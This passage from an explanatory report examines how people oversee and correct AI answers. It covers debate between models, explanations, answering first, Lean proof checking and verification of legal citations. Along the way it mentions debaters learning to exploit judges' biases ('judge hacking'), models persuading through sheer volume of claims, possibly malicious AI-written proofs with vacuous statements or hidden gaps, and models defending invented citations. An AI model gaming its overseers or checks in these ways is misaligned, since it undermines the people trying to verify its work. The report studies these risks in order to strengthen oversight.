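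The physicians in this study supplied independent answers, and the rule set how much each should count, so no physician was the final judge. *Artificial Intelligence in Healthcare*, a 2026 review, describes a trial of 50 physicians with the more usual arrangement, in which the physician consults a model and then decides. Access to the model did not significantly improve their diagnostic reasoning, although the model did well alone. In *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026), physicians with AI help corrected between 35% and 47% of their wrong first diagnoses, but they also sometimes gave up a right diagnosis for the AI's wrong one.

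These studies suggest that a hospital could get more from its doctors' knowledge by recording their diagnoses before they see the AI's and letting a rule combine the two. They don't prove that a rule beats a physician at combining the same answers, because they used different cases and measures. Adding a physician may also help less as models improve, since Zöller and colleagues found that it helped the best model least, and all five models are now old. The cases may have been harder than everyday ones, because the editors who selected them may have favoured instructive cases.

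### Conditions for a useful override

The results support four conditions under which an operator is likely to improve on the AI.

A person's errors should differ from the AI's. But some differences reflect caution more than knowledge, and those may not require a person. In Shi, Christ and colleagues' household tasks with explicit instructions, committees correctly refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, while Sonnet correctly refused only two that the committees accepted. Sonnet correctly accepted 15 safe tasks that the committees refused, while the committees correctly accepted only one that Sonnet refused. Overall, the committees were right in 49 of these disagreements and Sonnet in 17, but making Sonnet more cautious might have achieved part of that gain.

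The person should have information that the AI lacks. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model in which a person and an AI together can be more accurate than either alone only within a certain range of AI ability. Below that range, the harm from misusing the AI's advice outweighs its benefit when the person's information overlaps heavily with the AI's. Above it, the person does better to leave the answer to the AI. The range narrows as the overlap grows. An analyst who knows a decisive fact that the models lack, such as the patients' third drug, meets the condition of having separate information, but one who has only reread the models' answers doesn't.

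The person should be good at the task and at judging the AI, and people may need feedback to learn the second skill. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) reexamined the studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review and found that only 10 of the 74 gave participants the correct answers as they went along. In conditions with feedback, the person and the AI together scored on average 0.12 higher than the better of the two alone, compared with 0.17 lower in conditions without it. The difference was concentrated in studies where the AI also explained its answers. The evidence is tentative, because neither average was clearly different from zero and no study had varied feedback experimentally.

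She also needs a signal of when to intervene. The questions about culture in Shi, Christ and colleagues' study happened to provide one, which was the number of statements Sonnet marked as true. Each question offered several statements, and raters and models marked each as true or false. Among the questions where Sonnet and the committee disagreed, the committee was right in 96 cases and Sonnet in 23 when Sonnet had marked more than one statement as true. When Sonnet had marked exactly one, Sonnet was right in 133 cases and the committee in 20. Using the committee's answer only when Sonnet marked more than one statement would have corrected 73 more answers than it made wrong, a gain of about 6 points over Sonnet alone.

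That rule probably wouldn't work elsewhere. The researchers found the pattern after seeing the results, and it relies on 93% of the questions having exactly one true statement. For the analyst, a better signal might be that the models disagree, or that a cited paper doesn't contain what a model attributed to it.

A person can test a signal by recording each override of the combined answer that it prompts and later checking who was right. For yes-or-no claims, every override either corrects an error or creates one, so following the signal improves accuracy only if more than half of the overrides are right. In Mishra and colleagues' used-car experiment, about two thirds of the overrides were wrong.

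## Whether debate, explanations and answering first make people better judges

An operator who overrules an AI improves on it only if she rejects its wrong answers much more readily than its right ones. Designers have tried to help her by having models debate each other in front of her, attaching explanations or sources to answers, and making her answer before she sees the AI's answer.

A remedy can seem to improve a person's judgment when it has only changed how much they trust the AI. Suppose an analyst accepts 90% of a model's right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If a warning lowers both figures by 20 percentage points, she catches more errors but also rejects more right answers, and the gap between the figures is still 20 points. If a remedy lowers only the second figure, to 50%, the gap doubles to 40 points, and she has become better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

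### Two models argue opposite answers

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018 that people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves by having the systems debate each other. Two equally capable models argue for opposite answers, and a judge decides which is right. Each model has to defend its side to the end, so the operator always sees an objection. In the debates between models described earlier, each model could change its answer, and the groups usually ended up agreeing.

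The proposal assumes that lying convincingly is harder than refuting a lie. A false answer conflicts with the facts somewhere. The opponent needs to find only one such conflict, and the judge needs to check only that point. Suppose one model tells the analyst that a paper reports bleeding in patients, and the other replies that the methods section describes rats. She can settle this by reading one paragraph, even if she could not have predicted the interaction herself.

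Debate can fail in several ways. If both debaters learned the same false fact, the one defending the correct answer may have no good reply. A false argument may have so many steps that the opponent can't find the faulty one. Debaters trained to win may also learn to exploit the judge's biases, which researchers call judge hacking. And a judge who can't look anything up has to rely on the debaters for the facts. In one debate about US policy on supersonic flight in the 1970s, one model cited Concorde, which carried paying passengers from 1976. The other replied, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist." The principle is sound, but supersonic passenger planes did exist, and a judge who had never heard of Concorde might well prefer this reply.

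### What debate did for human judges

That example comes from *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), which reports five experiments with 507 people in total. In the main test, 92 people chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known scientific or technological development. They then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns each of at most 100 words, and chose again. A comparison group of 80 people instead questioned a single model that argued for either the true or the false statement.

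| | Single advocate | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% |
| Wrong first answers corrected | 16 of 39 | 19 of 54 |
| Right first answers given up | 18 of 41 | 4 of 38 |
| Average confidence before and after (0 to 100) | 57 and 73 | 58 and 68 |

The single advocate changed many people's answers, but about as often from right to wrong as from wrong to right, and it raised their confidence the most. Debate corrected a slightly smaller share of the wrong answers, but people rarely gave up a right one.

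The debate group began below the 50% expected from guessing because of the study's design. Before the specific question, participants said which of two general statements they believed, for example that humans have or have not built supersonic aircraft. The researchers kept the groups with right and wrong general beliefs about equal in size, and they wrote each false specific statement to fit the wrong general belief. Accuracy rose from 61.7% to 70.2% among people with the right belief and from 20.0% to 44.4% among people with the wrong belief, which is still slightly worse than guessing.

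The improvement from 41.3% to 57.6% is statistically significant, and people who were merely guessing again would have given up right answers about as often as wrong ones. But the final score was only 53 right answers out of 92, which coin flips would match or beat about one time in eleven. Debate therefore corrected many errors in this experiment but did not make people reliable judges.

Carro and colleagues obtained their highest score, 65.3%, by combining judges. After 216 people had read debates, the researchers sorted them into 72 groups of three who had read the same one and weighted each vote by the person's stated confidence. If two people chose the false statement with confidences of 40 and 45 and a third chose the true one with a confidence of 95, the true statement would win. The same method gave 45.8% before the debates. An ordinary majority vote after the debates gave 62.5%,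 so most of the gain didn't depend on the weights. Letting people discuss the debate with each other didn't improve the score.

An analyst working alone has no other votes to combine with her own, but she could keep the verdicts she is confident in and pass the others to a colleague. When people judged after a debate and their confidence was at least 75, they were right 74% of the time, compared with 61% for all judgements. This approach would be risky after hearing only one side, because hearing a single advocate raised people's confidence without raising their accuracy.

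Carro and colleagues describe earlier results as mixed. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that short debates did not help people answer hard questions about a text. In 2023, Julian Michael and colleagues found that debate beat a single advocate when the debaters could see a text hidden from the judge. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues found that debates between models also helped in this situation. The same year, Zachary Kenton and colleagues used weaker models as judges and found that, without a hidden text, debate did not consistently beat letting the judge answer directly. In 2025, Salman Rahman and colleagues tested debate on claims about COVID-19 and climate change. Their human judges also became more accurate, though by less than those in the newer experiment.

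In some of the hidden-text experiments, debaters could quote passages that the software had verified, so part of the benefit may have come from giving the judge genuine evidence. Carro and colleagues' debaters couldn't provide such evidence, which makes the study's positive result more surprising. The result still needs repeating with more people and with statements that experts have checked.

### Persuasion by volume

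If debaters can win by being persuasive, a better model may just be better at defending a falsehood. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, used 18,978 conversations to test how persuasive current models are. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted people's agreement with a policy by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale. AI shifted it 4.6 points more, although the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours.

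The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it gives. It wrote 294 words per reply, while the debaters wrote 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it was no more persuasive than debaters who had trained against it. The limit also cut the number of checkable claims it made per conversation from about 37 to 12. Across 13 groups of human and AI persuaders, the number of claims predicted persuasion very well, better than the number of accurate claims did. People also had little sense of when they were being given false information. The share of false claims barely correlated (0.05) with their impression that their partner had "lied or made things up".

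This is bad news for an operator who relies on a single fluent adviser. It is weaker evidence against debate, because Hackenburg and colleagues tested one persuader at a time, with no opponent to point out false claims. Their topics were also political opinions, so the experiment measured attitude change, which can be reasonable or unreasonable. In a debate between two copies of a model with the same word limit, neither can win by saying more. Carro and colleagues' participants gave up right answers less readily than wrong ones, which suggests that people can distinguish true claims from false ones with an opponent's help.

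A sensible design would limit both sides to the same short length, because a debater that can make 37 claims in one conversation leaves its opponent too much to refute and the operator too much to check.

### One model writes both cases

A simpler version has one model write an argument for each answer. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) tested this on 192 people in *Confirmation bias*. Each person answered four two-option questions about contract law, evidence law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. Everyone could question an OpenAI model that gave the right answer to three of the four when asked directly. Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both answers.

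Participants who read both arguments ended with 73% of their answers right, compared with 69% for the others, but the arguments did not significantly increase how much people improved. Copying the model's direct answers would have given 75%. On the questions that the model got wrong, people who had read both arguments were significantly more accurate, and the researchers found no matching loss on the questions it got right. However, they had not planned this comparison in advance, and each participant saw only one question that the model got wrong.

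People sometimes gave the right answer without detecting an error. Recchia and colleagues read the 72 conversations in which someone answered correctly although the model's direct answer was wrong. In 20 of them, the model happened to support the right answer this time. In 40, the person drew out contradictions or combined information from several questions. This skill would be less useful with a model that makes consistent mistakes.

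The second experiment let people search the web, which should help much more than reading more text from the same model. Recchia and colleagues paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For each question, the freelancers saw a written answer from GPT-4 and then spent about 20 minutes researching. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half the freelancers also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. These research questions made no significant difference (73% right with them, 74% without), perhaps because many of them were unhelpful. Experts thought that only about 40% would help.

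After people did their research, they were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less in those cases. Recchia and colleagues attribute the rise to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that fits what one already believes. A wrong answer usually contains many true statements. An analyst who looks up three of them and finds them correct may feel she has checked the conclusion, even though those statements were never in doubt.

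Another ten people researched the same questions without seeing any AI answer and were right 73% of the time. Two of them scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored only 50% and 58%. The group was tiny and not randomly chosen, but the results suggest that seeing the answer first can hold back good researchers as well as help poor ones.

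In the published version, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) also examine a well-known success from 2022, in which Samuel Bowman and colleagues found that people talking to a model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. On general knowledge questions, the conversations that ended in a right answer were shorter, averaging 4.5 turns compared with 5.6 for those that ended in a wrong one. Recchia and colleagues suggest that many people answered when they knew the answer and otherwise copied the model, although harder questions may simply have led to longer conversations. This strategy works while people know things that the model doesn't, but its benefit shrinks as models improve, and it involves no skill at judging the model's arguments. Recchia and colleagues add that their own disappointing results apply only to the simple methods they tested.

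### When an explanation helps

An explanation helps the analyst catch an error only if checking the explanation is easier than working out the answer herself. She can easily check "The study was on rats; see the first paragraph of the methods" by reading that paragraph. "Both drugs compete for the same liver enzyme, which raises their levels in the blood" may be harder, because she would need almost as much pharmacology to check it as to answer the question. If she can't check an explanation, she can only judge whether it sounds right, and a model can write a plausible explanation for a wrong answer too.

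Irons, Cooper and colleagues (2026) compared sources with explanations directly. They asked 162 people to judge answers that an AI had supposedly extracted from articles about endangered animals, such as where a study took place. On average, 30% of the answers were wrong. One group could open the full article, a second saw the three paragraphs that best matched the answer, and a third saw only an AI-written explanation. The acceptance rates in the table are calculated from the paper's overall accuracy and acceptance figures.

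| What people could see | Seconds per correct judgement | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full article | 45.8 | 91% | 26% |
| Three paragraphs | 33.0 | 84% | 19% |
| AI explanation | 25.4 | 98% | 60% |

The paragraphs saved more than a quarter of the time and left the gap between the two acceptance rates unchanged, at about 65 points. People became a little more sceptical but no worse at judging. The explanation saved more time but reduced the gap to about 38 points. People were just as confident in their judgements with the explanation as with the article.

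The comparison was somewhat unfair to explanations, because the researchers told participants that a different AI would check each answer but had instructed that AI to justify the answer it was given. A model told to look for mistakes might have done better. Short extracts have limits too. For answers that summarised a larger part of the article, such as its main finding, people with the full article were significantly more accurate than those with the explanation, and people with the paragraphs scored in between.

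In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) chose a task in which participants mostly could not check the answers. High-school graduates judged an AI's answers to problems from a very difficult Indian engineering entrance exam, and half of the answers were wrong. Each of five groups saw something different alongside the answer.

| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Gap |
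|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6 points |
| A case for the answer | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16 points |
| A summary of the model's reasoning | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15 points |
| The model's full reasoning | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21 points |
| Cases for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 21 points |

Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation helped people tell right answers from wrong ones. Their figures don't quite support this, because the gap between how often people accepted right answers and wrong ones was just as wide when they saw the full reasoning. The two-sided explanation made people more cautious, so they accepted fewer wrong answers, but also fewer right ones, than with the full reasoning. That would suit an analyst who fears a missed bleeding risk more than a needless warning. But with only 25 people in each group and four wrong answers per person, a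 difference of seven points between two groups could easily be due to chance.

The two experiments suggest that an explanation can be better than nothing but much worse than the source. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, where participants had no evidence to go on, a one-sided explanation slightly widened the gap. In Irons and colleagues' experiment, people given an explanation did far worse than people who could read the relevant text. This agrees with a 2025 study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues. According to Palod and colleagues' summary, that study found that explanations made people rely more on a model's answers, whether right or wrong, while sources made them rely less on the wrong ones.

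People's opinions of explanations are not much help in choosing between them. Palod and colleagues' participants most often found the one-sided case helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer (83% of the time), although a different model had written that case afterwards. They found the AI's actual reasoning helpful only 57% of the time.

### Answering first

Cognitive forcing makes people think before they can accept advice, for example by requiring them to give their own answer first. An analyst who has to answer before she sees the panel's answer must look at the evidence, so the panel can then correct her view instead of becoming the starting point for it. In 2021, Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos reported that cognitive forcing can reduce over-reliance on AI.

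A recent medical trial found no such benefit. In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) asked 48 participants to classify 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal. The researchers describe them all as physicians, but 18 were final-year medical students. Half saw the AI's verdict before they listened. The other half listened and answered before seeing the verdict, and could then change their answer. Everyone had read that the AI was 96% accurate.

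The AI's accuracy fell from 90% on the first ten recordings to 60% on the next ten, 50% on the third ten and 0% on the last ten. For the last ten, the screen also showed the picture of the sound from a different recording, as an extra sign that something had gone wrong.

Across both groups, accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. Copying the AI would have given 90% in the first block. In the last block, participants who had answered first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who had seen the AI's verdict first. The researchers had predicted that answering first would help. However, individual scores varied so much that a difference of this size between two groups of 24 could be due to chance, and the groups did not differ significantly over the whole experiment. The trial is therefore better evidence that answering first failed to help than that it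 did harm.

The accuracy of people's first answers did not fall significantly as the AI got worse, even when the picture and the sound didn't match. Their final answers were less accurate than their first answers in each of the last three blocks. In the last block the AI was always wrong, so it contradicted every right first answer and agreed with every wrong one. Any fall in accuracy after people saw its verdict must have come from them giving up right answers.

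Participants seem to have doubted themselves more than the AI. Their confidence in their first answers fell sooner than their trust in the AI, although those answers had not become less accurate. Trust fell only from 3.4 to 3.0 on a five-point scale. Only 12.5% of participants mentioned without being asked that the system had become less reliable, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked whether it had changed.

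In the experiments on numerical estimates described earlier, people who answered first tended to give advice too little weight. The heart-sound trial found nearly the reverse, perhaps because of the stated accuracy of 96%. Someone who believes that figure should usually defer. People who answer first can compare their answer with the AI's, but the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong.

First answers could still be useful when many are examined together. Suppose physicians working alone are right 75% of the time and their mistakes are independent of the AI's. They will disagree on 30% of recordings with an AI that is 90% accurate, and on 75% with one that is always wrong. A hospital that recorded the first answers would soon notice such a jump, even if no single physician did. Schlicker and colleagues likewise suggest that hospitals and developers are better placed than busy physicians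 to detect a failing system.

### Better detection or a change in trust

Showing people the relevant passage is the best supported of these remedies, because it made checking easier without making people worse judges. Debate is the next best supported. It helped people distinguish true statements from false ones in the experiment by Carro and colleagues, but that experiment was fairly small, and earlier results were mixed. Arguments for both answers may help when the model is wrong, but the evidence comes from an unplanned comparison and a small study. A single advocate mainly raises confidence. A one-sided explanation mainly raises trust when people could have read the source instead. Answering first has not reliably improved detection.

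Debate and two-sided arguments could be particularly useful when all four of the analyst's models wrongly answer that the drugs are safe together. She could tell one of them to make the best case that the combination causes bleeding, and it might mention a study that none of the answers had cited. But she could just as easily tell a model to argue against a right answer, so an objection is useful to her only if it contains a fact she can look up.

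## Claims that can be settled by a check

An operator verifies a claim by testing it against something other than opinion, such as a proof checker, a test run, a source or a measurement. Once she has done this, she doesn't have to judge how convincing an argument sounds.

Four models can agree that a paper reports bleeding in patients, and the analyst can find their summaries plausible and feel sure of them, even though the paper is about rats. Agreement, plausibility and confidence are facts about the models or the analyst, not the paper. She can settle the claim by opening the paper, because what it reports doesn't depend on what anyone believes.

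A good check would give a different result if the claim were false. Asking a model "Are you sure?" is a poor check because a model that invented a citation may well defend it.

A check settles only the claim it tests. Checking a paper can confirm that thirty patients taking two drugs together bled, but that count doesn't show that the drugs caused the bleeding.

### What it costs to check a claim

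Some claims are hard to produce and easy to check, and others are the reverse.

| Claim | Cost to produce | Cost to check | What is left for the operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterexample to a general rule | Possibly a long search | Often one calculation | Confirm that the rule covers the example |
| Machine-checked proof | Hours of computing or years of human work | Usually minutes or hours of computing | Confirm that the formal statement is the intended one |
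| Code with tests | Minutes with a model | Seconds to run the tests, longer to write good ones | Decide whether the tests cover what matters |
| Quotation with a source | Seconds | Minutes | Read the passage and decide whether it supports the claim |
| Forecast | Seconds | Little work, but a wait | Fix the date and the outcome in advance, and act before the answer is known |
| Causal claim | Seconds | Months or years if it needs a new trial | Judge the existing studies and whether they apply |
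| Moral judgement | Seconds | No check settles it | Check the facts behind it, then decide |

The rule that *n*² + *n* + 41 is prime for every whole number *n* holds from 0 to 39, so someone who tries a few values will probably believe it. At *n* = 40, the result is 1,681, which is 41 × 41. Anyone can confirm this with one multiplication, whether or not the person or model that found the counterexample is reliable.

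With code, whoever writes the tests decides what counts as success. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a web app whose author defined success as passing two official test suites, and proved only a few other properties. Passing tests is evidence that code works, but most of the silent defects in Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment remained because the supplied tests didn't cover them.

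A forecast can be checked once the outcome is known, but one outcome is weak evidence of whether a probability was right. If a model gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, the 70% may still have been correct. The operator needs many such forecasts to see whether events given a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time.

Models have made every kind of claim in the table easier to produce, but only some kinds, including mathematical results, easier to check. *Lean for the working mathematician* (Taylor, 2026) gives instructions with which any mathematician who subscribes to a leading AI model can have a computer check their own results. Claims that depend on following patients for five years have not become comparably easier to check.

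### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

On 6 October 2026, OpenAI posted 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, with solutions or progress on 372 open mathematical problems. The average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro, according to OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics*. A mathematician might need weeks to check one long paper by hand, so the model produced results far faster than people could check them.

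The next day, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts. Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reports that a single sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and affected a construction used in the other two. Other papers in the release also depend on each other. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026) point out in *On mass-produced math* that the 62-page solution to Hilbert's tenth problem for rational numbers uses two other new results from the same release.

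About 45% of the papers came with code in Lean, a programming language for writing mathematical statements and their proofs. A small program called the kernel checks that every step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog about the language, reports that none of the three withdrawn papers had Lean code. The kernel would have rejected the faulty step.

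Leech and colleagues counted only 78 counterexamples among the 372 results. Most of the others were general proofs, which a single calculation can't verify. A proof checker is most useful for these.

### What a proof checker leaves open

A proof checker settles whether a formal statement has a valid proof, but not whether the statement is the one its author meant. Xena gives an example in which the code appears to state Fermat's Last Theorem, that no positive whole numbers satisfy *a*ⁿ + *b*ⁿ = *c*ⁿ when *n* is 3 or more. But the number type in the Lean code includes 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so the statement is false.

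A mistake that makes a theorem's statement false is fairly harmless, because nobody can prove the statement and the author will soon notice. A mistake that makes the statement too easy to prove is more dangerous. If someone accidentally required *n* to be both at least 3 and at most 2, no number would qualify, so the theorem would be trivially true and the kernel would accept a proof of it. An operator who saw only that the proof had passed would not notice the mistake.

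The code may also prove less than the paper does. Xena found that for about 38 of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the code does not state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but its code covers only Corollary 5.4. OpenAI had posted the code it had and never claimed that it covered every main theorem, so an operator who took "comes with Lean code" to mean "fully checked" would have made that mistake herself.

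Someone who receives an AI-written proof in Lean can check it as follows:

1. Read the formal statement and the definitions it uses, and compare them with the theorem in the paper.
2. Compile the code, preferably in isolation from the rest of the computer, since unread code could do damage.
3. List the axioms the proof uses. Lean lets an author skip a step with the word "sorry", and the list exposes any such gap, along with any axiom the author added.
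4. Run the proof through Lean's comparator tool, which confirms that it proves exactly the statement in a separate, trusted file and can recheck it with several independent kernels.

The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* recommends the last step for any proof that might be malicious, including AI-generated proofs that nobody has reviewed. Even with that step, a person has to get the trusted file right.

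The first step can take a minute or be close to impossible. One of OpenAI's results shows that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros in part of the region where they could lie. Its formal statement is nine lines long and uses a definition from Mathlib, Lean's main library, which experts maintain. The company Axiom proved the classification of finite simple groups in Lean, but its statement depends on around 5,600 lines of definitions. When the Xena post was written, its author had met nobody who claimed to have checked them all carefully, and thought the best evidence that the statement was right was that Axiom's code had proved it. That is reasonable evidence if a mistake in the definitions would probably have made the theorem false, but it gives less assurance than reading them.

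Compiling can be a problem too. The same author ran out of memory trying to compile Anthropic's 13 million lines on Fermat's Last Theorem, and managed it only on a borrowed machine with 96 processor cores.

The kernel is software and can have bugs. AI systems found several in 2026, which led Lean's developers to add more kernels (de Moura, 2026, *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*). One of them, con-leche, comes with a computer-checked proof of its own consistency. *Riemann con leche* (Breitner, 2026) reports that mathematicians used con-leche to check an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis that appeared in November 2026. Breitner had not yet seen an AI exploit a kernel bug without being asked. For most operators, a misread statement is much more likely to cause an error than a faulty kernel.

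Checking that a proof is valid doesn't show whether its author gave proper credit. In August 2026, experts accused OpenAI of research misconduct over earlier results, according to Scientific American's *OpenAI's latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* (2026).

### Grading the Ramanujan Challenge

When a proof is in ordinary prose, somebody still has to judge it. Sorani, Narayanan and colleagues (2026), in *Ramanujan Challenge Results*, faced this task after inviting the public to use AI on ten research problems in number theory. They received 228 submissions, with 4,802 pages of proofs and more than a million lines of code.

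Each problem was a formula for a mathematical constant, which a computer can test to many decimal places. This checks the formula but not the proof. Of the submissions whose code made only numerical checks, 6% had a correct prose proof, compared with 52% of those whose code worked through the algebra symbolically.

To help with grading, the researchers built the following procedure:

1. Run all the code and record whether it works and whether any Lean proof has gaps.
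2. Have one AI summarise the prose proof and list its problems, and have another do the same for the code without seeing the prose.
3. Have an AI compare the two summaries and list the conflicts.
4. Give all this to a grader, who rates the prose and the code separately as correct, partial or seriously flawed.

They tested the procedure with three AI models as graders and used human verdicts as the standard.

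| | Prose, without procedure | Prose, with procedure | Code, without procedure | Code, with procedure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI grader agreed with the human | 66.2% | 63.3% | 54.2% | 63.3% |
| AI grader wrongly rated the work correct | 7.1% | 4.9% | 23.6% | 11.7% |

On prose, the AI graders mostly became stricter with the procedure. Their acceptance rate fell from about 72% to 64% for correct proofs and from about 12% to 8% for the others, so the gap between the two rates did not widen. On code, they accepted fewer flawed submissions and rejected fewer correct ones, so their judgement improved. Perhaps running the code gave them firmer evidence than another summary would have, but the researchers did not test the steps separately. The improvement started from a low base, since a grader who rated all code "partial" would have agreed with the humans 54.2% of the time.

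These figures depend on the accuracy of the human verdicts. Only one person graded each part of a submission, so it is unknown how often two experts would have disagreed. The graders also read AI summaries and used an AI assistant, so some of their errors may have come from the models.

Relying on a single grader is less of a worry for Lean code, because the expert had to inspect only the statement, the definitions and any unproved assumptions. That inspection was still necessary, because two of four Lean solutions to one of the open conjectures did not formalise the conjecture at all. One of the other two was a complete and correct proof.

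### Pooling findings that someone can check

A panel is much more useful when the operator can check what each model reports. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and asked AI systems to review them. Some errors were false statements, and others were gaps, such as a missing explanation of how the researchers had calculated their main measure. Individual systems caught between 30 and 71 errors. Together, the general-purpose models caught 91, and adding two commercial review tools raised the total to 93.

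Earlier experiments found that voting among models often fails to beat the best single model when no check is available. Pooling works better when claims can be checked, because only one model has to find an error. If five models each have a 30% chance of detecting an error, independently, at least one will detect it 83% of the time. A majority will detect it only 16% of the time, so a vote would usually reject the finding. The operator doesn't need a majority because she can check the page for the error herself.

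The analyst should therefore ask her four models for studies and specific objections as well as verdicts.

Pooling works only if the models catch different errors. In Litvak's test, running the same model three times caught no additional errors, but combining different models did.

Combining several set-ups increases the operator's workload. The eleven set-ups in Litvak's results made about 3,640 comments on the ten papers, or 364 per paper. At two minutes each, checking them all would take about twelve hours per paper, although many were presumably duplicates. Litvak did not measure how many comments were wrong. Some that matched no planted error may have identified real problems in the original papers, and others were probably false alarms. An AI matched the comments to the errors, with only some checks by hand, so the exact scores are uncertain.

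All seven errors that every system missed were omissions. In one case, Litvak had deleted a statement that the researchers had reported all their measures, and no system flagged that it was missing. Checking the models' findings can't reveal an omission that isn't among them. An operator can partly make up for this with her own list of what the text should include. The analyst's list might include kidney disease, a third drug and the patients' ages.

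### Checking a citation

For most operators, the everyday case is a citation. It takes seconds to produce and usually minutes to check:

1. Find the source in a library catalogue, a court database or the publisher's site, without relying on the model that cited it.
2. Find the passage that is supposed to support the claim.
3. Compare the two, including who took part in the study, what dose they took and what the researchers measured.
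4. Look for a later retraction, correction or court ruling that undermines the source.

*How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) makes similar distinctions for lawyers. The Free Law Project's free lookup tool shows whether a case exists. Someone has to read the case to find out whether it supports the argument, and a separate service, a citator, shows whether a later court has overturned it. None of these checks shows whether an argument harms the client; a lawyer who knows the client's case has to judge that. A failed lookup is only a warning, because even a database with 18 million citations may lack a real one.

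A source can be real and still fail the third step. On 4 December 2026, the Nebraska Supreme Court found two invented cases in a lawyer's brief. Newsroom America's *THE CAT ANOMALY #22* (2026) reports that a public tracker listed this as an AI incident, although the lawyer denied using AI to write that section and the court never established where the cases came from. Someone who cited the ruling as proof of an AI error would be citing a real document that doesn't support the claim. The lawyer did admit to not checking enough, and the court held that the duty to verify applies whether or not a lawyer uses AI.

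Many people have signed court documents without checking that the decisions cited in them exist. In the best-known case, *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), a New York judge penalised two lawyers for a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had made up. The researcher Damien Charlotin's database of court decisions involving such material had reached 2,334 cases by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). Most involve people who represented themselves, but Hicks puts the number involving licensed lawyers at more than 800.

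Britain has had similar cases. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism found at least 25 cases with AI problems in 2026, according to Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one, a $21 million dispute, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented. A senior crown prosecutor also cited a nonexistent precedent to the High Court, according to a Guardian report recounted in The Cedar Lounge Revolution's *AI 'hallucinations' in court?* (2026).

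These lawyers were trained to look up cases and had a professional duty to do so. Their failures are therefore stronger evidence against premise 3 (that operators will use their ability to check in routine work) than against premise 2 (that they have this ability).

The counts don't show how common such failures are, because they leave out invented citations that nobody noticed and those that lawyers caught before filing. Charlotin thinks there are not that many cases, all things considered. The quarterly figures fell from 462 to 435 and then 376 during 2026, which he attributes largely to better AI. If invented cases keep getting rarer, a larger share of the remaining errors will be real cases that don't support the point they're cited for, and a quick lookup won't catch those.

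### Measuring what the operator adds

An operator's change to an answer has verifiable value if an outside check would confirm it. Replacing a false "no" with a true "yes" counts, while a smoother sentence doesn't. To find out whether the analyst adds such value, her organisation could keep a record of her work:

1. Before starting, choose the best model from its results on earlier questions and choose a fixed rule, such as a majority vote with ties going to that model.
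2. Write each claim so that a check can settle it, and state what would make it true.
3. Save every model's answer from before the models see each other's work.
4. Record the analyst's own answer before she sees the panel's, then her final answer and her reason for any change.
5. Later, have someone settle each claim without knowing who gave which answer.
6. Score the analyst, the best model and the rule on the same claims.

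Suppose the organisation does this for 200 yes-or-no claims.

| Source | Right answers out of 200 |
|---|---|
| Analyst's first answers | 130 |
| Majority vote | 160 |
| Best model, chosen in advance | 166 |
| Analyst's final answers | 169 |

The analyst overruled the vote 27 times and was right in 18 of those cases, a net gain of nine. Flipping a coin in each case would do at least that well about one time in sixteen. She differed from the best model 25 times and was right 14 times, a net gain of three, and coin flips would do at least that well about one time in three. So she probably improves on the vote, but 200 claims are too few to show that she improves on the best model. If she had recorded only her final answers, the rise from her first score of 130 to 169 would have looked like the result of human judgement, when most of it could have come from copying the panel.

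Her recorded reasons may be more useful than the total. If she based 15 of the 18 successful changes on a source she had opened, and most of the nine failures on a feeling that an answer was wrong, she should keep opening sources and stop acting on the feeling. The override condition then applies to each kind of reason separately.

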